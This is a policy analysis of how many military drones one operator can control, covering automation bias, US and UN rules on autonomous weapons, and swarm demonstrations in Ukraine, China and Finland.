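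The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants tighter restrictions on autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that they attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone arrives, but a tank remains a military object. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. Both rules would help commanders foresee the results of an attack.

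### Automation bias and misplaced blame

A commander or operator may be formally in charge and still leave the real decision to a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer suggests and overlook evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

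Similar errors have killed people in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board noted in a review published in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators had too little time and too little reason to doubt the system's output, even though they weren't supervising a swarm.

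The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame for such a system a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she could hardly have prevented. If an operator can veto attacks by 50 drones, and all 50 propose one within ten minutes, the operator has 12 seconds for each. The log will show that a person allowed every strike, although the operator had no time to check any of them properly.

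This objection is strong against relying on an overloaded operator's veto, but weaker against command responsibility. The commander who gave one person 50 drones, or the official who approved the system, had time to think. An army could hold them responsible for the workload as well as for the strike. It may not do so in practice, because the operator's name is in the log and it is easy to blame only that person.

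Having more people doesn't guarantee accountability either. The Kabul strike directly involved 22 people, and in December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish any of them. One likely reason is that each person made only part of the mistake. The accountability argument therefore supports giving somebody enough time and authority to judge each attack, but not necessarily giving each aircraft its own pilot.

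Concern about responsibility for killing explains little of the present gap between experiments and practice on surveillance and transit flights, where nobody decides to kill. Even for armed drones, little evidence suggests that it determined the number of aircraft per operator, since the Air Force's 2009 plan for shared control covered aircraft that carry missiles.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" as a fixed amount of time or attention, and it doesn't limit how many drones one operator can control.

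The directive instead distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though some defensive systems are exempt. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and does not need this review. One person could therefore direct 100 drones towards chosen targets without triggering the review, while a single drone that selects its own targets could trigger it even with ten people watching.

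The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further human input. These requirements put a commander in a better position to answer for an attack, but they don't ensure that an operator has time to deal with several requests at once.

US policy was under pressure from several directions in 2026. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. By then, a Senate panel had approved its own rules on the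 subject, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for the work. Such a command would have more reason than a community of pilots to raise the number of drones per operator, so it might reduce institutional caution. Neither the president's order nor the proposed command by itself replaces Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the directive's wording since 2023.

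### What the UN talks have produced

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a report that could form the basis of future rules. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the report also included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

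The final text weakened some of the conditions that would help a commander answer for a whole attack. Human Rights Watch reports that the text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes. The ICRC had argued in August that requirements for testing and predictability were essential to meaningful human control. In den Bosch also softened a requirement that people understand the weapons' capabilities, because understanding is hard to ensure. The revised text requires only that they can be understood, as he explains in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so a weapon could meet the requirement even if the operator on duty doesn't understand it.

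The report also leaves open which equipment counts as part of an autonomous weapon. It describes one as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, other equipment may confirm it, and a third component may attack, and these roles may change from one strike to the next. It may then be hard to say who the operator is, let alone how many drones that person controls.

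Governments disagree about what "control" requires. Turkey said that the report should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia says that each state should decide the form of control for itself. Under either position, a state could accept the report and still let one operator supervise hundreds of armed drones.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, but the convention's review conference in November did not start such negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the wording changed during the final night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The conference also dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty,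 but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the main result. The talks will continue until 2028, with no commitment to a legally binding outcome.

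## What the gap means for claims about AI-enabled swarms

"One person controls N drones" can describe an operator who guides every drone to its target or one who presses a launch button and watches. Governments and companies made several such claims in 2026, often crediting artificial intelligence, and in one of them N was above 200. N alone is not enough to tell whether armed forces will soon need far fewer people.

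### Questions to ask about a ratio

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Who else took part? | The operator ratio leaves out loaders, mechanics, launch crews and safety staff |
| For how long? | A half-hour trial needs no relief shift, and the peak number may last only a minute |
| What was the task? | Following a route takes far less attention than chasing a car |
| What was the opposition? | Jamming and losses give the operator more to do |
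| Who approved strikes? | Each approver can check only so many targets an hour |
| How many drones completed the task? | Launching 100 drones achieves little if only 20 arrive |

Suppose one operator sends out 50 drones and 30 of them complete the task. Nine other people load, launch and recover the drones, and the whole job takes four hours. A second unit has four pilots, who fly one drone each, and four helpers. In the same four hours each pilot makes ten flights, and six succeed. One way to compare the units is:

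output per person-hour = tasks completed / (people × hours)

The first unit gets 30/(10 × 4) = 0.75 and the second gets 24/(8 × 4) = 0.75, so the first uses people no more efficiently even though its operator ratio is 50 times as high. It can still put 50 drones over the enemy at once, which may be very valuable. The comparison is fair only if both units face similar opposition and check their targets equally carefully.

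### Cargo drones, bombers and small swarms in Ukraine

Ukrainian units use at least three arrangements in combat that give one person several drones. One battalion delivers cargo under group control. Lasar's Group shares one pilot among several bombers. Other units use software from the company Swarmer, which coordinates small groups of attack drones. Public accounts answer the six questions as follows:

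| | Cargo drones | Lasar's Group | Swarmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones per operator | Not stated | Up to five | Usually three |
| Who else took part | Not stated | Not stated | A planner and a navigator |
| Period | One month | Over 50 minutes of flight per raid | More than 100 missions by one unit |
| Task | Carrying supplies | Bombing targets 35 to 60 km away | Finding and bombing enemy positions |
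| Opposition | Jamming | Not stated | Jamming |
| Strike approval | None needed | Not stated, but the pilot lines up each strike | The operator orders each attack |
| Tasks completed | Deliveries doubled | Not stated | Not stated |

The only result in the table is the doubling of deliveries that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in November 2026, which is a smaller gain than the saving in the operator's time might suggest. Suppose a cargo drone flies for 20 minutes each way. A pilot who steers it by hand throughout can make 1.5 deliveries an hour. A pilot who takes over only for the last three minutes before delivery can make up to 20, or 13 times as many, if the drones arrive one after another. The battalion may have used group control for only some flights. It may also have run short of drones, charged batteries, or people to load the drones.

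Electronic warfare could still affect the drones, because they rely on what the ministry calls secure communications and the operator needs a link to take over at the end. The ministry's claim that flying without satellite navigation makes them invulnerable to it is therefore too strong. Loss figures would show how well the system resists jamming, but the ministry gives none.

Mukhina, whose article draws on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, reports that each pilot in Lasar's Group controls at most five bombers. If a bomber flies for 25 minutes each way and needs the pilot for five minutes at the target, the fan-out formula gives 50/5 + 1 = 11 bombers per pilot. The group uses fewer than half that number, even though it is short of pilots and software flies the route. It may not have more bombers ready, or it may keep some of each pilot's time free for emergencies.

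Sharing a pilot also spreads the attack over time. If each strike takes five minutes to line up, the fifth begins 20 minutes after the first, which gives the defenders time to react. A commander who wants five bombs to hit at the same time still needs more pilots or more automation.

Reconnaissance may be a better opportunity. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimates in Mukhina's article that reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. His company's modules fly a small quadcopter to an observation point, where it works for 30 to 40 minutes before flying back. The pilot only turns the camera, so one pilot can run several of these drones, although somebody still has to watch the video from each.

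### How many drones Swarmer's software controls

Reports about Swarmer give numbers from three to 690, but these describe very different things. Most come from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which Cherevko (2025) summarises in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. *Drone Swarms Go to War* adds the design limit.

| Number of drones | What it describes |
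|---|---|
| 3 | A typical combat mission |
| Up to 8 | The most that other units had launched at once |
| Up to 25 | Tests |
| 100 | A test that the company was preparing |
| 690 | The number the company designed the software to manage |

On a typical mission, one drone looks for targets and two large quadcopters drop bombs. The operator marks a search area and orders an attack after seeing a target in the reconnaissance video. The software then selects which bomber attacks and when, based on each one's distance from the target, battery power and remaining bombs. If a drone's battery runs low, the others adapt, so the group is a real swarm, though a small one. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms*, analysts called these missions the first known routine use of swarm technology in war.

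The crew has three people instead of nine, so a three-drone mission has one drone per crew member instead of one for every three people. That is a big improvement for an army short of soldiers, and the crew ratio is more informative than the ratio of three drones per operator. But the three people are an operator, a planner and a navigator, so the count seems to leave out whoever loads the bombers.

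Loading could become the harder problem as the swarm grows. Each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs. If a swarm of 25 drones had one scout and 24 fully loaded bombers, people would have to load 600 bombs. At a minute per bomb, that is ten hours of work.

Communications also limit the size of a swarm. *Drone Swarms Go to War* says that the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, so an order to abort may go out almost a minute late. If each transmission approved one target, approving 690 targets would take eleven and a half hours. Cherevko reports that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. If every drone shares data with every other, three drones need three links, 25 need 300, and 100 need 4,950. Engineers can avoid this growth by having drones share less or exchange data only with their neighbours, but then each drone has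 less information about the rest.

Veselov, writing for Militarnyi in August 2026, still gave three, eight and twenty-five as the numbers to discuss, and described combat use as tactical in scale. The public evidence does not clearly show that a typical mission used more drones than a year earlier, though Swarmer or its customers may have gone further without saying so.

### Large attacks without a high operator ratio

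An army can launch a large attack without giving any operator more drones to control. Operation Spiderweb used 117 small drones against Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Militarnyi attributes the operation's success to the choice of targets, deception, logistics and timing, not to coordination among the drones.

Giving each operator more drones would have saved little labor. Suppose that 50 people prepared the operation for eighteen months, and that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot, who trained for a month. Preparation would then have taken 900 person-months and pilot training 117. Replacing the 117 pilots with one would have reduced the total by about 11%.

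Russia's Shahed raids need few pilots, since most of the drones follow assigned routes. Planners also vary the altitudes and mix in decoys, some without warheads, so that air defences waste ammunition. Russia can tolerate losing most of the drones. At the monthly hit rates of roughly 20% to 32% seen in late 2025, a raid by 300 strike drones would score about 60 to 96 hits. Veselov notes that some decoys may also relay communications, which could be a step towards a swarm.

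Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* similarly contrasts research on adaptive swarms with recent attacks by Iran, which relied on large numbers of drones, and Ukraine, which relied on audacity. Such attacks suit fixed targets like airfields, factories and power stations. Having one operator control many drones is more useful against trucks and launchers that move, because someone or something has to find them after the drones have taken off. A military that mainly wants to hit fixed targets may gain more from producing cheap drones than from software that lets one soldier direct them.

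### Demonstrations in China and Finland

On 20 January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026), software assigns the drones their tasks and switches them between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) also attributes the figure to the military's own account of the test.

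DroneXL (2026) reports that the drones were fixed-wing aircraft and took off from several vehicles at once. Other people had to load and position those vehicles, so the 200 is a claim about the number of drones per operator. It would be remarkable if the soldier redirected the drones in flight, but less so if the soldier chose a plan and the software carried it out.

A second Chinese claim comes from CETC, a large state-owned electronics company, which says one person can control a swarm of 96 drones, according to Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes what appears to be the same system, called Atlas. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and a separate command vehicle manages up to 96, so a full swarm needs two launchers and one command vehicle. If each vehicle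 had a crew of three, the ratio would be about 11 drones per person, not counting mechanics. That would still be far higher than most drone units manage.

In the Atlas demonstration, the organisers put three similar-looking targets in a strike zone, and the system picked out the command vehicle and attacked it. A system that guessed would have been right one time in three, so one success is weak evidence of target recognition. Five successes in a row would be much stronger evidence, since a system that guessed would manage that only once in 243 attempts. A more realistic test would also include camouflage, vehicles the system should leave alone, and an enemy trying to jam or shoot down the drones.

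The engineers also said on television that, without any signal, the drones could "operate entirely on their own without human controls". This ability is useful under jamming, but it weakens the claim that one person controls 96 drones, because that person can't redirect or stop any of them once the link is gone. A more exact claim would be that one person can launch 96 drones and direct them while communications last.

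A European demonstration was more specific about strike approval. On 2 December 2026, the Finnish company Patria and the AI company NestAI presented a system called SWARMR at a training area in Finland. *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland* (Singsit, 2026) describes the event as closed. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026), one operator directs a mix of reconnaissance and attack drones, and a human approves every attack. The drones find their position by camera if jamming blocks satellite navigation, and they keep coordinating with each other if the link to the ground fails.

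Camera navigation leaves the operator with fewer lost drones to deal with. Coordination without a link lets drones continue the mission, but they still can't attack newly found targets without a human's approval.

Nexithon Technologies argues that a demonstration can't test the most important promise about SWARMR, which is that it will keep improving after an army buys it. New behaviour needs new certification, and somebody has to decide who may install it on drones already in service. This matters for staffing as well as purchasing, because an army that updates its swarm every month needs people to test each update, and they belong in the staffing ratio even if they never go near the front.

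Other companies make vaguer claims. In June 2026 the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling multiple aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. "Multiple" could mean two, which the US Air Force had already achieved with Predators in 2005.

### The Pentagon's prize for command software

The US military is trying to buy software that would work with many types of drone. In January 2026 it opened a competition with up to $100 million in awards for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for a fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes a series of increasingly difficult trials, in which companies would drop out if they failed one. Winners could move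 straight to contracts for wider use.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said he wanted people to command drones in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Plain-language commands would have helped the commanders at Fort Campbell, who struggled most when they had to write new orders or choose vehicles by hand. In the earlier example of 100 drones searching a town, halving the time per order would cut the operator's work from nine minutes to four and a half.

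Plain language can be ambiguous, though. "Stop anyone crossing the bridge" might mean block the road, report the crossing or open fire. The software may guess wrong, and asking the commander which one was meant uses up some of the time it saved. Donovan also wanted the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", to always understand what the system is doing and why. With a fleet of hundreds, understanding this could take more of the commander's attention than giving the orders.

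In November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends. The announcement says the programme enables one operator to direct a mixed fleet, but doesn't give the fleet's size. The competition is good evidence that the Pentagon wants a higher operator ratio and is willing to pay for it, but it can't yet show what ratio an ordinary soldier would achieve.

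### What better AI could change

AI can take over some of the work that keeps ratios low much more easily than the rest.

| Work | What better AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Fly without satellites and avoid collisions | Dealing with unfamiliar faults |
| Target recognition | Find and classify vehicles and equipment | Judging unclear cases |
| Task allocation | Send the nearest suitable drone and replace losses | Setting goals and priorities |
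| Watching video | Summarise hours of film and flag changes | Checking what leads to a strike |
| Loading and repair | Predict faults and plan the work | The physical work, until machines can do it |
| Strike approval | Gather evidence and estimate harm | The decision, unless the rules change |
| Answering for a strike | Keep a better record | A person who knew enough to be responsible |

Navigation is furthest along, since Ukrainian cargo drones and bombers already fly most of their routes without a pilot. Ground robots are behind aircraft. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the Ukrainian company DevDroid says in Mukhina's article that its robots cross only short stretches without a link before the operator takes over again. Roads near the front have craters and no markings, so ground robots get stuck more easily than aircraft.

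Target recognition has also advanced. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it successfully, with the help of a map that a person had drawn. The map is an important qualification, but it may also be a sensible way to divide the work. Spending ten minutes marking an area may save a person many separate decisions later, provided the area contains nobody the drone should spare.

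People also have to maintain the models. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that operators may have to modify and retrain a drone's machine-learning model for a new or complex environment. Recognition software has improved greatly, so this may happen less often now, but an enemy can deliberately create new conditions by changing camouflage.

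Summarising video could save the most attention on surveillance flights. Five reconnaissance drones that each film for 35 minutes produce almost three hours of video. If software reduced this to ten minutes of important moments, one person could watch the whole summary. Software might also detect things that tired people miss, such as the child who appeared on video two minutes before the Kabul strike. But a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell what the software left out.

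The physical work is harder to remove. *Stronger together* (2026), an article on swarms, says that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a programmed path. If two of those six controlled the drone and four did everything else, ten drones would need 60 people. Better AI that let two people control all ten would reduce the total to 42, still more than four per drone.

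Strike approval depends on rules as well as technology. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed sending ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut about two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers died, and no person approved the individual attacks. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. A force willing to risk killing the wrong people could therefore have removed the approval bottleneck years ago. More accurate software reduces that risk, but a government still has to decide how much risk to accept and who is responsible for mistakes.

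### How quickly ratios could rise

There are good reasons to expect the number of drones per operator to rise quickly. Training a pilot takes months, whereas an army can copy a software update to thousands of drones. Armies short of soldiers have a strong incentive to install such updates, especially if an enemy does so first. Past ratios were also low partly because software could not fly a route under jamming or recognise a truck, and AI has improved quickly at both.

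Cheap drones weaken the argument for staffing according to peak workload. An air force can't let a $30 million Reaper crash because its pilot was busy with another aircraft. But Chulyk estimates that a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. If one operator has 20 such drones and two are lost because they all needed help at once, replacing them costs at most $6,000. Many commanders would accept that to avoid finding another 19 pilots.

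Packing drones into launchers would also reduce the work near the front. If a factory loads 48 drones into a vehicle, the soldiers who drive it don't have to arm them one at a time. Civilians far from the fighting do the loading instead, which helps an army that is short of soldiers but not of factory workers, even if the total number of people involved hardly changes.

Interceptor drones could show the fastest rise. Their targets are other drones, so a correct hit kills nobody on board, and there is often little time to ask for permission. In Mukhina's article, Maksym Savanevskyi of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law predicted in August that Ukrainian companies would field automatic systems for shooting down Shaheds by the end of 2026. His company's module already scans the sky, detects targets at twice the distance a human eye can, and marks them for a pilot. The next step is to let the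 software finish the attack. The main dangers would be hitting a friendly aircraft or dropping debris on people below.

The cost of automation could slow all this down. A pilot-flown night attack drone with software that locks onto a target costs about $700. A fully automated one costs $3,000, so it has to hit more than four times as many targets to be worth buying for its hits alone. Sine Engineering argues that one can replace up to ten simpler drones on hard missions, but the company sells autonomy modules. Savanevskyi prefers to add target lock to cheap drones, which he says makes them two to four times as effective, but each operator would still control only one drone.

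Some military users also find that new technology adds to their work. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the US Air Force's purchasing office, said that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that he was discussing, among other things, drones that will fly alongside crewed aircraft. These drones will carry many sensors, and the person deciding what to attack must interpret their data during a fight. Cropsey proposed better technology and a display as simple to use as a phone, so he did not think the problem was permanent. His example is unusually demanding because a fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly.

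The case for a rapid increase in drones per operator is therefore convincing for some tasks and weak for others. Operators will probably soon handle many more cargo drones, reconnaissance drones and interceptors, and many more attack drones in areas that civilians have left, because software can do most of the work, a lost drone costs little, and nobody needs to study each target for long. Armed surveillance over a town should change more slowly. Better cameras and faster summaries will help the crew, but someone still has to decide whether the person they are watching is the target.
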